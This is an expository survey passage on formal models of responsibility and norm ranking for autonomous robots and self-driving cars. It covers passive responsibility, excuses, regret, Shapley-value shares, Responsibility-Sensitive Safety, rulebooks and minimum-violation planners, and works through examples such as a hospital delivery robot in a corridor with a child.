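Parker and colleagues turn the test for passive responsibility into an ordinary planning problem. The solver runs two copies of the situation. In one, the agent follows π, and in the other, it may do anything. Everyone else must act identically in both. The solver searches for a case in which the first copy ends badly and the second ends well. If there is no such case, the agent can follow π without risk of passive responsibility.

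Under this test, emptying the bin is better than doing nothing, although best-case choice ranked the two equally. If an agent does nothing, the others may do nothing either, and the agent would then be passively responsible for the full bin, a risk it avoids by emptying the bin itself. Grandi and colleagues apply the same test to their toy-sharing robot, where worst-case choice could not distinguish between handing the toys out peacefully and taking one back. The robot is responsible for breaking the rule against taking if it takes a toy from a child, but it cannot be responsible if it takes nothing, even if one of the children breaks the rule.

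### Averting together what nobody can avert alone

Parker and colleagues prove that this kind of caution can coordinate agents that cannot communicate. If every agent follows a plan under which it does not anticipate passive responsibility for missing some goal, the agents achieve that goal unless it was impossible from the start.

In a simple case, two agents from the paper each stand next to their own table. The goal is for both tables to be lifted. Neither agent can guarantee this, because the other may do nothing. An agent that does nothing risks passive responsibility, because if the other agent lifts its own table, the goal fails only because of the idle agent. An agent that lifts its table avoids this risk, because the goal can then fail only if the other agent does nothing, which the first cannot change. Two agents that avoid anticipated responsibility will therefore both lift their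 tables.

The case also shows why the agents need to look ahead. If both stay idle, neither is passively responsible afterwards, because lifting one table would not have been enough, so a purely backward-looking rule would fault neither. Yet each agent faced the possibility that the other would lift, in which case its own idleness would have been decisive.

The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose the agents miss a goal that they could have achieved. Failure is certain when all their plans are fixed, but not when none are. If we release the agents from their plans one at a time, failure must therefore stop being certain at some step. Given suitable behaviour by the agents released earlier, the choice of the agent released at that step would decide whether the goal was achieved. That agent must have anticipated passive responsibility, which contradicts the assumption.

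The theorem applies only if all the agents share the goal, know what every action does and follow a plan of the required kind. They may be unsure of the starting state, but the result must depend only on that state and their actions. If a table leg can snap by chance, the agents may do everything right and still fail. A child playing in a corridor is not planning to avoid responsibility, so the theorem does not apply when the delivery robot encounters her.

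There may also be no plan that avoids the risk of passive responsibility. Suppose two robots meet head-on and will block each other unless both keep left or both keep right. Whichever side one robot chooses, the other may choose differently, and the first could then have prevented the blockage by choosing the other side. Each plan therefore carries a risk of passive responsibility. The robots need a convention, such as keeping left, and the theorem does not supply one.

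### Responsible for each failure but not for both

An agent with several norms may break more than one at once. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, imagine a robot, Anna, that cleans a shopping centre while a customer, Ben, helps or gets in the way. Suppose Anna could have watered the plants or emptied the bins, but not both, and did neither. She is responsible for the dry plants and for the full bins, because she could have prevented either one. But this doesn't make her responsible for the two failures together, since no plan would have prevented both. If it did, she would be as responsible as a robot that could have done both jobs.

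The same thing can happen in the corridor. If the robot creeps past and the child runs at it, the robot hurts her and delivers late. The Wait plan would have kept her safe and the Fast plan would have led to an on-time delivery, but no plan would have done both.

Parker and colleagues therefore compare what happened with what would have happened under one alternative plan at a time. The robot's responsibility relative to that alternative is the list of norms that were kept in one history and broken in the other. The list includes norms that the robot kept but would have broken under the alternative, because these partly make up for the norms it broke. To compare two lists, they start with the highest-priority norms and subtract the number broken from the number kept. They consider lower priorities only if the lists tie.

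The agent judges a plan in advance by the worst list of failures that any single history could produce. Pooling the failures from all possible histories would be misleading, because it can make a plan that completes fewer jobs look better. In one example, Anna has a plan that always completes four of five jobs, but which four depends on what Ben does. Across all the possible histories, she could be responsible for any of three failures. Another plan always completes the same three jobs, so pooling gives only two failures, even though this plan completes fewer jobs every time.

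### Excuses

Passive responsibility can seem unfair, because an agent has to choose before it knows what the others will do. The two robots meeting head-on risk it whatever they choose. Parker and colleagues therefore let the agent answer an accuser who points to an alternative plan that would have turned out better. The agent has a *weak excuse* if its own plan would have been better than that alternative under at least one way the others could have acted. A robot that passed on the left and blocked the way can reply that passing on the right would have been worse if the other robot had also gone left.

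A *strong excuse* must also offset the accusation, which means the agent's plan must have been capable of beating the alternative by at least as much as the alternative actually beat it. This requirement seems fairer, but it can produce cycles. Each entry in the table below is the number of equally important jobs that Anna completes.

| Anna's plan | Ben's behaviour 1 | Ben's behaviour 2 | Ben's behaviour 3 |
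|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Under behaviour 1, A beats B by three jobs, while B never beats A by more than two, so Anna has no strong excuse for choosing B over A. By the same reasoning, she has none for choosing C over B or A over C. A rule that requires a strong excuse against every alternative therefore leaves her no plan to choose.

The paper therefore relies on weak excuses. An agent bears *inexcusable* passive responsibility if it could have done better with an alternative that it had no weak excuse for not choosing. Such an alternative dominates the agent's plan, so an agent can rule out inexcusable responsibility by choosing a non-dominated plan.

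A weak excuse is easy to find. In the corridor, the robot can excuse driving at full speed into a running child by pointing out that Fast would have been the best plan if she had stayed put. The excuse would be just as valid even if only one child in a million stayed put, because the definition of a weak excuse doesn't use probabilities.

### Regret

Regret measures how much better the agent could have done. The *regret* of plan π, when everyone else follows strategy ε, is

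R(π, ε) = C(π, ε) − min over π′ of C(π′, ε)

where C is the violation cost and the minimum is over all the plans the agent could have chosen. In the corridor, the lowest costs in the three columns are 0, 2 and 6, which gives these regrets:

| Plan | Child stays put | Child wanders across | Child runs at the robot | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Slow | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
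| Wait | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

A robot that minimises its largest regret chooses Slow. Slow also has the lowest expected violation, but the robot doesn't need probabilities to minimise regret. If it instead minimised the worst-case violation, it would choose Wait, because Slow can lead to a violation of 8. Regret is lower than this total because it excludes the 6 that were unavoidable once the child ran.

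Unlike worst-case choice, the method depends on how bad each outcome is, as well as how the outcomes rank. If creeping into a running child caused a harm of more than 10 instead of 6, the largest regret for Slow would rise above 6 and the robot would wait.

Regret can also change when the robot gains an option that it doesn't use. Suppose it can call a nurse, who comes at once if the child runs but slowly otherwise, so that calling has costs of 12, 12 and 1. The lowest cost in the last column falls from 6 to 1, which raises the largest regret to 7 for Slow and 19 for Fast. The largest regret stays at 6 for Wait and is 12 for calling the nurse. The robot therefore switches from Slow to Wait, even though it won't call the nurse. This looks irrational if only the consequences of each plan matter. It makes more sense if the robot is trying to avoid responsibility, because the nurse gives it a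 way to prevent harm that it couldn't prevent before.

Parker and colleagues define regret *symbolically*, as the list of norms itself rather than a number. They argue that this makes explanations more useful. A robot could explain that both plans might needlessly leave the bins full, but that one would at least get the plants watered, instead of reporting a regret of 0.8 for one plan and 0.4 for the other.

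The paper proves that a plan minimises anticipated passive responsibility exactly when it minimises symbolic regret, because both compare what happened with the best the agent could have done given everyone else's behaviour. A plan minimises inexcusable responsibility exactly when it is non-dominated. A non-dominated plan that minimises regret therefore minimises both kinds of responsibility, and the paper proves that at least one such plan always exists. If a regret-minimising plan is dominated, the plan that dominates it does at least as well in every case, so the dominating plan's worst regret cannot be greater. The agent can switch to that plan and repeat the check. It has finitely many distinct plans, so it eventually reaches one that nothing dominates.

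The symbolic version loses the advantage that regret has in the corridor, because it records which norms the robot broke but not how badly. If safety and punctuality have equal priority, the robot never breaks more norms with Fast than with either of the other plans, so it drives at full speed. If safety has priority, the robot waits. It never chooses Slow, because a short delay and a long one both count as late. Separate norms for short and long delays, and for minor and serious injuries, could capture these differences in severity.

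Parker and colleagues themselves doubt that agents should always minimise the largest regret, because another non-dominated plan may have a slightly larger regret in one unlikely case and much smaller regrets in all the others. For some applications, they would require only that a plan be non-dominated. This requirement seems too weak for a robot near children, because Fast meets it so easily.

### The link with best-effort plans

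In *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024) connect these ideas with the search for best-effort plans. They consider a single goal and let the agent and its environment respond to each other. A plan is *dominant* if it achieves the goal in every case where some plan could. They prove that an agent anticipates passive responsibility for missing the goal exactly when its plan is not dominant, and inexcusable responsibility exactly when its plan is not best-effort.

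Their example is a robot that decides in the morning and again in the evening whether to water a plant, when it may also rain. Suppose the plant should get water exactly once. If the robot waters it in the morning and rain falls in the evening, the robot is passively responsible for the excess, since it could have left the plant alone. But it has an excuse, because leaving the plant alone would have failed on a dry day. Both plans are best-effort and neither is dominant. If the plant should get no water at all, never watering it is dominant, even though rain could still water it.

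Unlike a best-effort plan, a dominant plan does not always exist. When one does, every best-effort plan is dominant. De Giacomo and colleagues conclude that an agent need only avoid inexcusable responsibility, because it will then also avoid passive responsibility whenever possible.

Combining conflicting norms into one goal is as risky here as it was for best-effort plans. If the robot's only goal is to both keep the child safe and deliver on time, Fast is dominant, and the robot could injure the child without being responsible, even passively, for missing that goal. If safety is a separate goal, the robot is responsible for the injury.

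They also consider how to assign responsibility afterwards, knowing only what happened. After a collision, nobody may know whether the child would have run if the robot had waited. Their definition holds the agent responsible if it would be responsible under at least one environment strategy that fits the observed events. This errs on the side of holding the agent responsible, which may suit a safety investigation better than a trial.

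Checking a given plan for inexcusable responsibility is harder (2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the goal) than checking it for passive responsibility (PSPACE-complete). Both checks take only polynomial time in the size of the plan. Looking for a plan that avoids either kind of responsibility is as hard as looking for one that guarantees the goal.

### Dividing responsibility when chance is involved

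These definitions give a yes-or-no answer and ignore how likely each outcome was. *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu, Najib and Oren, 2025) extends causal responsibility to games that involve chance and presents a formal language for reasoning about it. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) calculates each agent's share of responsibility.

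They imagine two cars approaching a snowy junction. If the first car brakes, it has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop. For the second car, the chance is 0.6. They crash if neither stops. Suppose that neither brakes, so that a crash is certain. To divide the responsibility, Mu and Najib first work out the lowest possible chance of a crash if some cars keep to their actual behaviour and the rest do all they can to prevent it:

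| Cars that keep to their actual behaviour | Lowest chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| First car only | 0.6 |
| Second car only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

A car's share is the amount it adds to this chance, averaged over the two possible orders of adding the cars. Game theorists call this average the *Shapley value*.

First car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

Second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

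The shares add up to 0.88, which is the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. The first car has the larger share because its brakes would have been more likely to prevent the crash.

Mu and Najib then let each car maximise its expected reward minus λ times its share of responsibility, where λ is the weight placed on responsibility. They look for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither car could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In their example, λ is 10, braking is worth 3 to the first car and 1 to the second, driving on is worth 2 and 3, and a crash subtracts 3 and 1. They report an equilibrium in which the cars brake with probabilities of 0.42 and 0.625.

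This result must be wrong, because the formula behind it gives a crash zero probability when neither car brakes, whereas in the model a crash is then certain. With the correct probabilities, the first car always brakes and the second never does. Braking would reduce the second car's share only from 0.08 to zero, which doesn't make up for the lost reward unless λ is above 24. So even a car that is penalized for responsibility may drive on if its brakes are poor.

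All these measures depend on an outcome that happens, or on its probability under everyone's actual behaviour, so they don't assign responsibility for taking a risk as such. If the robot speeds past a child who happens to stand still, it has caused no harm to be responsible for. *Reasoning about group responsibility for exceeding risk threshold in one-shot games* adds responsibility for making the probability of harm unacceptably high, whether or not any harm follows. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) develops a logic for such judgements that also covers time and what the agents know, and gives an efficient procedure for checking them in a given model.

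### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known use of responsibility as a safety standard is in driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They start from the fact that no car can be guaranteed to avoid every accident. For example, a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't escape if its neighbour swerves into it. They therefore aim for the weaker guarantee that the car will never cause an accident.

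The model turns ordinary ideas about careful driving into formulas. A car must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way when another driver fails to yield. It must take care where its view is blocked, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. For following another car, the minimum safe distance is

d = max{0, uρ + ½aρ² + (u + aρ)² / (2b) − v² / (2B)}

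The car behind travels at speed u and the car in front at speed v. The car behind takes time ρ to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or more. The car in front brakes at no more than B. The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the braking distance of the car in front.

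Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. Let ρ be 1 second, and let a, b and B be 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If the gap falls below this, perhaps because another car has cut in, the rear car must brake until the gap is safe again.

The guarantee depends on the assumed limits. A designer who assumed that the car in front never brakes harder than 6 m/s² would accept a gap of 48.2 metres. If that car then braked at 8 m/s², the car behind could hit it while following its own rules. Assuming harder braking prevents more accidents but requires longer gaps, which other drivers will tend to fill.

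The RSS paper also argues that no collisions would happen if every road user followed the rules. This argument resembles the coordination theorem of Parker and colleagues and has the same weakness, since everyone has to take part. RSS improves on the theorem in one respect by supplying conventions about who must give way, so two cars can avoid the kind of deadlock that the robots meeting head-on could not resolve.

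Mobileye uses RSS in its driving systems. The model also influenced IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE. The standard lists the kinds of assumptions that a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard they may brake. Developers choose the numbers themselves and do not have to use RSS. The general approach has therefore gained more acceptance than any particular set of formulas.

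### Clean hands or safe people?

A critic may object that all these methods protect the agent from blame instead of keeping people safe. An injured child gains nothing from a proof that the robot was not responsible. Developers also have a reason to want such proofs, which may help them in court.

The objection is convincing against active responsibility. In the corridor example, a robot can avoid active responsibility for harm while driving at full speed past a child, because she might stay put. Avoiding active responsibility is a weak requirement, since for any single outcome some plan always meets it.

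The objection is much less convincing against passive responsibility. A robot that watches a child run towards an open stairwell does not cause her fall, but it is passively responsible if it could have blocked the way. Parker and colleagues argue that minimising anticipated responsibility makes an agent contribute as much as it can to keeping its norms. If it could have done more, it would have anticipated responsibility for the failure. Under this standard, the agent must therefore do everything it usefully can, and is excused only for harm it could not have prevented.

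Whether a harm counts as preventable depends on how the model represents other people. In the toy-sharing model, the children follow fixed sequences of actions, so the robot cannot be to blame when one child takes a toy from another, even if a distraction would have stopped it in real life. De Giacomo and colleagues let the environment respond to the agent, so the agent can be blamed for failing to influence others. A model that leaves out such influence understates the robot's responsibility.

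Because responsibility depends on ability, an agent can also reduce its responsibility by becoming less able to prevent harm. Suppose the first car at the snowy junction had worse brakes, with a 0.6 chance of failing to stop instead of 0.2. If neither car brakes, the first car's share of responsibility falls from 0.64 to 0.32. Yet the lowest achievable chance of a crash triples from 0.12 to 0.36. The manufacturer is responsible for the choice of brakes, so the assessment has to include the decisions that determined what the car could do, as well as its behaviour on the road.

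RSS has a similar problem with its assumptions. A car has to slow down near children only if designers treat a child running into the road as foreseeable. Otherwise it may keep its speed, and under the model it will not be responsible if it hits a child who runs out. The assumption doesn't change how likely the child is to do so. Designers therefore need to base their assumptions on evidence about how people behave, not on how people ought to behave.

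RSS also limits the duty to avoid an accident to cases where the car can do so without causing another. Suppose a child runs into the road and the car can miss her only by scraping a parked van. The rule doesn't require the car to swerve, although nearly everyone would want it to. Defenders can reply that a general permission to cause small accidents would make cars less predictable and invite mistakes about which accident is smaller. That justifies caution about swerving into other people, but it is a weak reason to let a child be badly injured to avoid denting a van.

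A better reply is that responsibility need not be the only standard. A planner could first exclude plans that might make it inexcusably responsible for harm, and then choose the remaining plan with the lowest expected harm. This would help in the van case only if the rules allowed the swerve. In the corridor, treating the child's safety as a separate norm excludes Fast and Slow, because Wait always keeps her safe and neither of them does. The robot would then always wait, as it does when safety has strict priority.

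## Ranking and weighing competing concerns

If a robot rejects every plan that could make it responsible for hurting the child, it ranks her safety above everything else. Designers can instead weigh safety against punctuality, or rank the two less rigidly. The table lists expected harm and expected delay separately, then combines them using two sets of weights.

| Plan | Expected harm | Expected delay | Total with equal weights | Total with delay counted double |
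|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Slow | 0.6 | 2 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Wait | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

### Weights and Pareto comparison

A *weighted sum* gives each concern i a weight wᵢ and selects the plan with the lowest value of

Σ wᵢ · Cᵢ(π), summing over all concerns i

where Cᵢ(π) is the expected violation cost of plan π for that concern. Equal weights select Slow, and doubling the weight on delay selects Fast. If harm has a weight of 1 and delay a weight of w, the robot waits when w is below 0.15, creeps past when it is between 0.15 and 1.1, and drives at full speed when it is higher. A designer who sets w at 1 is therefore only about 10% away from a robot that speeds past children.

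Weights ensure that no concern is ignored when enough is at stake, but they also mean that avoiding many trivial harms can justify a terrible one. With equal weights, sparing 2,001 patients a delay rated at 0.01 each would justify a collision rated at 20. Halder and colleagues also object that suitable weights vary from one driving situation to another, are easy to misinterpret, and often require designers to rescale the quantities first.

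A weighted sum can also miss a reasonable compromise. Suppose a fourth plan, Jog, has an expected harm of 1.9 and an expected delay of 1. It is safer than Fast and quicker than Slow, but it is never the best plan, whatever the weight, because it beats Fast only if w is below 0.9 and Slow only if w is above 1.3. A planner that is allowed to choose at random doesn't need Jog, since choosing between Fast and Slow by coin toss gives the same average delay and less harm on average. A hospital that wants its robots to behave predictably may still prefer Jog.

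*Pareto comparison* avoids weights. One plan is Pareto-better than another if it is no worse on any concern and better on at least one. This resembles dominance between plans, but it compares them concern by concern instead of case by case. It rejects any plan that has a Pareto-better alternative, which protects everyone from pointless sacrifices. In the corridor, it rejects none of the plans, because Fast has the least delay, Wait has the least harm, and Slow lies between them on both.

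It would also keep a plan that saved one second by killing the child. Grandi and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot can satisfy only one of two values, "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open". Unless somebody ranks these values, violating either one counts as a minimal sacrifice.

### Strict priority

Under *lexicographic priority*, the robot compares plans on the most important concern and considers the next one only if they tie. Formally, π is better than π′ if Cᵢ(π) < Cᵢ(π′) at the first concern i on which they differ. With harm first, the robot waits. It would still wait if the delay were rated at 6,000 instead of 6, although Slow has an expected harm of only 0.6. With delay first, it drives at full speed. Neither order selects Slow, the compromise, because lexicographic priority rejects any plan that is not among the best on the top concern.

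Designers might reasonably object that a delay rated at 6,000 must mean that the patient dies, so it should count as harm. But the ranking would then put harm to the child and harm to the patient on the same level, and the designers would still need a way to compare plans within that level.

Grandi and colleagues define two ways to compare plans at a given level when each value is either kept or broken. Under the *by set* method, one plan is better than another if it keeps every value the other keeps and at least one more. Under the *by count* method, which the toy-sharing robot uses, the better plan is the one that keeps more values.

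Suppose the robot knows that the child will run, and safety and punctuality have equal priority. Fast satisfies only punctuality, Wait satisfies only safety, and Slow satisfies neither. If we compare the sets of concerns each plan satisfies, Fast and Wait are both better than Slow, but neither is better than the other. If we count the concerns instead, Fast and Wait tie. Both methods rank Slow last, although it hurts the child much less than Fast does.

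Comparing plans by set never trades one value for another, but it can leave the robot undecided between a plan that keeps nine of ten equally ranked values and a plan that keeps only the tenth. Lower levels cannot decide between them, because those levels only break ties and these plans are not tied. Counting the values each plan keeps does decide, but the result depends on how the designers divide up the values. If they replaced punctuality with two norms, one for the ward and one for the pharmacy, Fast would keep two norms and Wait only one, so the robot would choose Fast and drive into the child.

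A ranking can also change with the situation. Grandi and colleagues give their robot an adjustable *degree of morality*, which determines where its task ranks among its values. Their blood-delivery robot puts avoiding danger first and not annoying people second. Its task normally comes third, so the robot asks the person blocking its way to move, and arrives late. When the blood is needed for urgent surgery, the task can move up to second, and the robot sounds its horn. Near the operating theatre, where the horn is dangerous, it asks politely even when the delivery is urgent. The researchers advise against ever ranking the task first.

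Strict priority makes decisions easy to explain, because a single value or level always determines the choice between two plans. Explaining a decision based on a weighted sum may involve every concern.

### Tolerances and partial orders

Strict priority can let a negligible difference decide between plans. Halder and colleagues compare a plan that costs 3.005 on the more important concern and 100 on the other with a plan that costs 3.006 and 2. The first plan wins because it is better by 0.001 on the more important concern, however much worse it is on the other.

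With a *tolerance* δ, like the one Alcaraz uses to balance violations against reward, small differences count as ties. The robot in the corridor then chooses the plan with the least delay among those whose harm is within δ of the safest plan's. It waits if δ is below 0.6, creeps past if δ is at least 0.6 but below 2.8, and drives at full speed if δ is 2.8 or more. A tolerance therefore allows creeping past, the compromise that strict priority excludes.

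Within the tolerance, however, harm does not count. Slow has an expected harm of 0.6 and a delay of 2. At δ = 2, the robot would replace it with a new plan that had an expected harm of 2 and a delay of 1.9, more than tripling the expected harm to reduce the delay by only 0.1.

Treating harms within a set tolerance as tied, and letting delay decide, can produce a cycle when plans are compared two at a time. Suppose plan A has a harm of 0 and a delay of 6, plan B a harm of 0.8 and a delay of 4, and plan C a harm of 1.6 and a delay of 2. With a tolerance of 1, B beats A and C beats B because of their shorter delays. But A beats C because its harm is lower by 1.6, which exceeds the tolerance. Comparing every plan's harm with the lowest harm avoids the cycle and selects B.

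Halder and colleagues avoid cycles by sorting violations into the severity grades described earlier and ranking plans by grade, since a plan's grade doesn't depend on what it is compared with. However, the lowest grade contains only plans with no violation, so grading makes no allowance for a very small risk of harm. If we graded expected harm in the corridor, Wait would still rank first with any thresholds, but the order of Fast and Slow would depend on them. If the first grade covered everything up to 3, the two would tie on harm and Fast would rank above Slow on delay.

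In one test, coarse grades led the planner to break its second-ranked rule more than necessary so that it could keep the third, an error called *order inversion*. Across 10,000 simple problems with eight rules, finer grades made such errors much smaller.

All these rankings put the concerns in a single order. In 2019, Censi and colleagues introduced *rulebooks*, which let designers leave some pairs of rules unranked. Plan π is at least as good as π′ if, for every rule that π breaks more seriously than π′ does, π′ breaks some higher-ranked rule more seriously than π does. This is Pareto comparison when no rule ranks above another, and strict priority when the rules form a single order.

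Rulebooks are most useful with three or more concerns. Suppose the robot can also take a detour through a storeroom, which hurts nobody and causes a delay of 2, but scratches a wall. The hospital ranks harm above both delay and damage, but doesn't rank delay against damage. The rulebook rules out Fast and Slow and leaves Wait and the detour. This fully protects the child without requiring anyone to decide how many minutes of delay are as bad as a scratch.

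But the robot still has to choose among the remaining plans. Halder and colleagues note that a rulebook can leave several solutions that it cannot compare. If the robot could not wait at the entrance, the rulebook would not rule out even a plan that delivered the medicine a week late to avoid the scratch.

### Minimum-violation planners for cars

Planners for self-driving cars have combined ranks and weights for more than a decade. In 2013, Reyes Castro and colleagues sorted traffic rules into three classes and minimised violations one class at a time. Staying off the pavement came first, and not crossing solid centre lines came second. The third class contained driving on the correct side, weighted 1, and not crossing dotted lines, weighted 10.

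In a simulation with two obstacles close together, the car originally returned to its lane between them. After the researchers added the rule about dotted lines, it stayed out of its lane until it had passed both, because weaving in and out now scored slightly worse (87.4 compared with 84.1). They also tested the planner on a self-driving golf cart at the National University of Singapore. At about 10 km/h, the cart moved into the oncoming lane to pass a stalled car and then returned to its own lane.

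The 2026 minimum-violation planner by Halder and colleagues ranks every rule separately and is meant as a backup. A normal planner first looks for a route that keeps all the rules. If that fails, a second program may try to repair the route. The minimum-violation planner takes over only if there is still no compliant route, perhaps because another driver has broken the rules or the rules are too strict. A safety operator or an automatic checker should then approve its route. Without approval, the car performs an emergency manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

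The planner grades each violation by its depth and remaining duration, then combines the grades into a single number:

s = Σ gᵢ · 2^Bᵢ, summing over all rules i

Here gᵢ is the grade for rule i, and Bᵢ is the number of binary digits needed to store the grades of all lower-ranked rules. A higher-ranked rule therefore outweighs all lower-ranked ones together. In one example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle and must avoid a collision, make progress and stay in its lane, in that order of priority. The collision grade takes up one binary digit, the progress grade three and the lane-keeping grade two. A route with grades of 0, 1 and 1 scores 4 + 1 = 5, while a route that collides, with grades of 1, 4 and 0, scores 32 + 16 = 48.

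When violations come in a limited number of grades, strict priority is equivalent to a weighted sum with enormous weights. In the main experiments, the planner had twelve rules. The top two had a single grade of violation and the others had up to 31, so a collision counted about 10¹⁵ times as much as one grade of lateness.

To find a route, the planner generates 1,000 random sequences of steering and acceleration, simulates and scores each one, and moves its current route towards the best of them. It repeats this 20 times with smaller variations and fewer samples, then returns the best route it found. Random search can miss the best route, but on the 10,000 simple problems where the researchers could calculate the optimum, the planner's score was on average 0.26% above the optimum, compared with 4.13% for an earlier version.

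The main demonstration was a simulated left turn at a busy junction. The car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane and prepared to cross. An impatient driver then cut in, and the car braked hard and followed the other vehicle. The planner predicted that every other vehicle would keep its current speed, so it reacted to the driver but did not anticipate the manoeuvre.

The researchers also ran the planner on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with the usual way of applying strict priority, which optimises one rule at a time and holds each result fixed while optimising the next. The usual method found no route in 51.3% of scenarios. In the rest, the two methods gave routes of nearly the same quality, but the new planner took 0.38 seconds on average and the usual method took 4.9 seconds. Compared with five other search methods that used the same scoring, the new planner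 did at least as well in 74.2% to 93.1% of scenarios.

These are good results for a search method, but they don't test the handover from the normal planner or the approval step. The planner is also not yet fast enough to run the junction test in real time, because the car replans every 0.2 seconds. Nor does an efficient search make the ranking of rules sound. Here, staying in lane ranks sixth and giving way at junctions seventh, so a slight drift out of lane counts as worse than any failure to give way, provided the car keeps its distance from others.

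### Penalties for breaking rules

Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, assign penalty points to each broken rule and add them up. In their simulated town, speeding carries one to three points depending on how far the agent exceeds the limit, ignoring a stop sign carries two, and entering a no-entry street carries three. On an ordinary journey, the agent minimizes its total penalty first and then its travel time. In an emergency, it reverses this order.

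On one route, the ordinary plan took 67 units of time, broke no rules and included a stop for a school bus. The emergency plan took 30 units, incurred 15 penalty points, and involved driving at up to 85 mph and going through a no-entry street. Because time has strict priority in an emergency, the agent would accept any number of penalty points to save one unit of time.

To limit this, the researchers forbid any plan that breaks a rule protecting pedestrians or children near school buses. If every plan would harm somebody, designers can replace the ban with an instruction to minimise such violations before anything else. The researchers also suggest setting a time limit and minimising penalties within it. In the corridor, a delay limit of 2 would exclude Wait, and the robot would choose Slow because it is safer than Fast.

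Tummala and Inclezan compared their agent with an earlier one that ignored all rules in emergencies and looked for the plan with the fewest steps. In six of 13 traffic scenarios, the new agent's emergency plan had more steps because the agent stopped for people. It took between 3.6 and 18.6 seconds to plan, while the earlier agent took at most 1.8, partly because the new agent also had to choose its speeds carefully. In 14 scenarios about moving between rooms, the new agent was faster, taking under half a second while the earlier one took more than two.

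One of the traffic scenarios shows how much a list of penalties can leave out. Pedestrians were crossing at the next junction, and the earlier agent drove through without stopping. The new agent stopped, but only after approaching at 85 mph on a street with a 25 mph limit. This is safe in the model because the agent always stops exactly where it intends to and pedestrians appear on schedule. On a real street, the approach would be the most dangerous part of the plan, but the ban covers only the failure to stop.

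### Agents with conflicting obligations

An agent may also have to weigh a promise against a chance to do more good. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) tests five agent designs in a simulated rescue. A user assigns the agent one of five victims, each of whom it must reach within 45 units of time. The agent can carry two victims and may pass others on the way. A norm forbids entering hazardous areas.

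The *amoral* agent only carries out its assignment. The *utilitarian* agent also detours to help a nearby victim if this raises a score that adds points for rescues and subtracts points for deaths, hazards and time. The *deontic* agent carries out its assignment but avoids hazards. The *utilitarian-deontic* agent avoids hazards and detours to help others. The *dutiful* agent does the same, but only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time.

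Each agent attempted the same 1,000 random scenarios twice. In the first condition, entering a hazardous square took six units of time instead of one. The dutiful agent rescued its assigned victim in 81.2% of scenarios, almost the same as the deontic agent (81.3%) and more than the amoral agent (72.6%), which lost time in the hazards. The dutiful agent also rescued the most victims overall. The utilitarian agent rescued its assigned victim least often.

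In the second condition, hazards broke the norm but took no extra time.

| Agent | Assigned victim rescued | Avoids hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 100% | No |
| Utilitarian | 63.3% | No |
| Deontic | 81.1% | Yes |
| Utilitarian-deontic | 50.7% | Yes |
| Dutiful | 81.1% | Yes |

The dutiful agent rescued 1.54 victims on average, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a part of moral decision-making separate from avoiding hazards and helping others.

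The comparison is less favourable to commitment than it looks, because the dutiful agent also looks further ahead. The agents that turn aside for others calculate the score at the moment they would pick up the extra victim, so it leaves out the assigned victim's death if that happens later as a result. The dutiful agent checks for that later death. A utilitarian agent that predicted the whole rescue might avoid many of the same mistakes without valuing commitments.

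The second condition also shows that giving a norm strict priority can lead to worse outcomes. The deontic agent lost nearly one in five of its assigned victims by avoiding areas that caused no damage or delay in this version of the simulation. The norm would make more sense if the hazards could injure the victims or disable the vehicle.

### Failing two people by changing course

When two claims are equal, neither weights nor ranks decide between them. Either choice is as good as the other, so the tie need not matter, but it can matter a great deal if the agent keeps reconsidering. Winfield, Blum and Liu discovered this problem in an early experiment with small wheeled robots (*Towards an Ethical Robot*, 2014).

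In one experiment, robot A had to reach a goal while avoiding a virtual hole in the floor. A second robot, H, stood in for a human and headed straight for the hole, which it could not detect. Every half second, A simulated about 30 possible actions and their consequences for both robots. If H was equally safe whatever A did, A chose an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise, it chose the action that was least dangerous for H. This kept H out of the hole every time, because A moved into H's path and H turned away to avoid a collision.

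The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole. Winfield (2014) gives the results of 33 runs in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*.

| Robots rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

In the 14 complete failures, A had enough time to save one robot. It started towards one, turned towards the other, and lost so much time that it reached neither. The successes depended partly on luck, because small differences in starting positions and timing sometimes let A detect one danger first and deal with it before the other could divert it.

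Frequent reconsideration helped A correct the errors that came from assuming H would keep moving in a straight line. The trouble was that A had no memory of its previous choice and no reason to stick to it. A simple remedy is to choose one robot at random and change course only if the other becomes clearly easier to save. Another is to check, before each change, that there is still time to complete the new rescue. The dutiful agent makes a similar check before it turns aside.

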